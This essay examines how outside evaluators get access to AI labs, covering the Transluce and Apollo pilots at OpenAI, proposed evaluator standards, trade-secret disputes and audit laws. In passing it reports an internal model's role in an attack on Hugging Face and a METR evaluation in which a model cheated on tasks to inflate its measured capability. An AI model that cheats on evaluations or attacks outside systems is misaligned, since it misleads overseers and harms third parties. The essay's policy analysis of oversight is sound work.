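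Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls its report, but OpenAI can have non-public information removed. Transluce can disclose whether the removals affected its conclusions.

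By far the most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was one of these, so if Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, it couldn't tell the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the full findings. The committee has authority over the company and could act on them, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

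Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, has different limits. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), it can remove the evidence behind a finding, which may make the conclusion difficult for others to check. Apollo also has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as an essential part of the agreement.

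Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything based on a conversation with an employee, unless it can establish the fact another way. If an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, she may be mistaken, so it is reasonable to check. But OpenAI shouldn't be the only one able to confirm its own mistake. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

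The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that evaluators can talk only to approved staff. Evaluators can, however, ask to speak to other employees. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

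Three former OpenAI safety researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, though it is fair for a company to start with a pilot. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access and wondering why they had to, given what Altman had publicly promised. All three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face review, and OpenAI had recently fired them for allegedly sharing information improperly with outsiders. They may have a grievance against the company, but current employees who know about the firings may also be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

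### Proposed rules for evaluators

Several groups have proposed standards for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes a voluntary one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are testing, and it includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. For embedded assessments, the forum also wants evaluators to have full editorial control and no significant commercial ties with the companies they assess.

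SecureBio's principles show how an evaluator can apply the standard. SecureBio discloses who funded each assessment, or that nobody did, and states in its public report if it had too little access. It shows the developer the report before publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information, but the developer has no authority to hide a poor result. SecureBio withholds information that could help someone cause harm, and it tells readers whether any cut affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

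OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report what claim they tested, how they elicited the capability, how much computing power they used and how they checked for errors. These details would help readers judge a test. In one METR evaluation, for example, a model appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating. The playbook makes all this detail subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns" and doesn't cover who decides whether a concern is justified.

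OpenAI's later principles address that issue more directly. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. OpenAI also accepts that evaluators should control their findings, while companies protect sensitive information.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. Evaluators would publish a report at least every three months, with their evidence and the terms they worked under. The developer would have a set time to correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether anything removed was important to its conclusions. To limit the effect of friendships and job offers, evaluators could rotate between companies or wait a set period before joining one they had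 assessed.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss a weaker option, an exit clause that would let a developer block a report as long as the public still learned that the review had taken place. Disclosing the review would still be somewhat useful, because a blocked report would usually be a bad sign. But the developer could blame a dispute over trade secrets, and readers would have no way to check. They include the option because it might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they recommend guaranteeing that developers cannot block findings.

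SecureBio, OpenAI and GovAI accept that evaluators should control their conclusions and that companies may protect secrets. They don't say who judges a company's claim that damaging evidence is a secret.

### The case for protecting secrets

Developers have legitimate secrets to protect. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that were very expensive to develop, including some unrelated to the assessment. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and nobody can make them forget what they have seen. Developers may also stop inviting evaluators if a review makes them lose their lead over competitors.

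Many of these risks arise when evaluators see the information, before they write anything. Company-owned devices, logs of what evaluators open and a waiting period before they join a competitor reduce the chance of a leak without restricting what the report says. A developer that takes these precautions has less need to control publication.

Some secrets are also part of the evidence. For example, the number of transcripts a company checks for misbehaviour may reveal how it trains its models, but readers need that number to judge whether the checks are adequate. An evaluator can sometimes give a range or a paraphrase instead, as METR did with the agents' reasoning. When this isn't possible, the developer should have to show that publishing the detail would do real damage, and someone outside the company should settle any disagreement.

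As with the reporting tiers for biological tests, agreeing in advance on what counts as a secret would make it harder for a company to call a figure confidential only when it looks bad.

While evaluations are voluntary, the hardest argument to answer is that strict terms will drive companies away. The Hugging Face report was worth having despite its limits, so METR and Redwood were probably right to accept the terms they were offered, but that doesn't mean OpenAI was right to impose them. If companies can choose evaluators partly by how little the evaluators ask for, each evaluator that accepts weak terms makes it harder for the next to insist on better ones.

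### What audit laws require

A law could take away the developer's power to refuse, but existing laws do so only partly. Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's requirements on their published safety frameworks. The audit doesn't test whether a model is dangerous, and a developer could pass it by following a weak framework.

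The developer also hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. Illinois could apply the experiment's findings by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having a second team repeat part of each audit.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, doesn't require outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by saying that it tested the model itself.

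The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further than SB 53 by calling for developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. But it requires "appropriate" access for these evaluators without defining the term.
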